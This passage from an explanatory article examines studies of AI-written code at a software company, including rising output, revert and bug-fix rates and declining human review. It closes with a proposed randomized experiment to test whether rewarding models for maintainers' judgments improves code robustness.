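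The tools have improved a great deal since then, but problems in merged code can long outlast the tool that introduced them. Kadam cites a study of AI-written commits in thousands of GitHub projects, which found that a substantial share of the issues those commits introduced remained in the latest version.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Hao He, had more reassuring results. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90% of them.

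The share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. AI-written changes didn't lead to disproportionately more bug fixes either. After merging one, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature there. Once the researchers accounted for this increased activity, the difference was 0.3 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

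At the company's 2026 level of AI use, the researchers estimate that each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts would then fall by about 22% as a share of all changes, even though there were more of them. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than any other kind of change. The data don't show whether those fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

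Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were looking less closely. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end. If they missed subtle design problems, the revert rate would have stayed flat even if those problems had become more common.

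Developers mainly revert changes that visibly break something soon after merging, so they would almost certainly leave the tangled warning in place. If someone redirected `LOG_WARNING()` a year later, a developer would probably repair the old lines in a new change. The records would then contain a bug fix, possibly by a different author, with no link to the original decision. Code that is merely slow to understand leaves even less evidence in the records.

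He and colleagues likewise regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Their findings are compatible with those from the Cursor projects because code can grow more complex for years without anyone reverting a change. The settings also differ. The company had generous budgets and newer models, and most of its gains came in code started since 2022, which had less old design to work around.

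### How field data could test a reward for taste

Unlike tests that researchers write in advance, project records show the effects of real changes, so they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But fragile code causes trouble only if someone edits it or something it depends on, so a year without problems may mean that the code is robust or that nobody touched it.

These records also can't separate the effects of training from the other effects of adopting an AI tool. When a team adopts one, the amount of code, the depth of review and the kind of work people attempt all change together. The models in these studies also differed in many ways besides the rewards used to train them, and some may already have learned from expert preferences. So neither rising complexity nor a flat revert rate can establish whether developers need to train models with a reward for taste.

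A company could run a cleaner experiment with two versions of a model whose training differed only in whether the reward included maintainers' judgments. It would assign incoming tasks to the two versions at random, hide the assignment from reviewers, and record for a year how often later edits broke each version's code and how long the repairs took. If later edits broke 3% of changes from the version trained without those judgments and 2% from the other, the company would need about 3,800 merged changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in the 2026 study averaged about 7,000 changes a month, so it could assign enough tasks in little more than a month. It would need more changes if breakages came in clusters, which is likely because one edit to a shared function can break dozens of changes at once.
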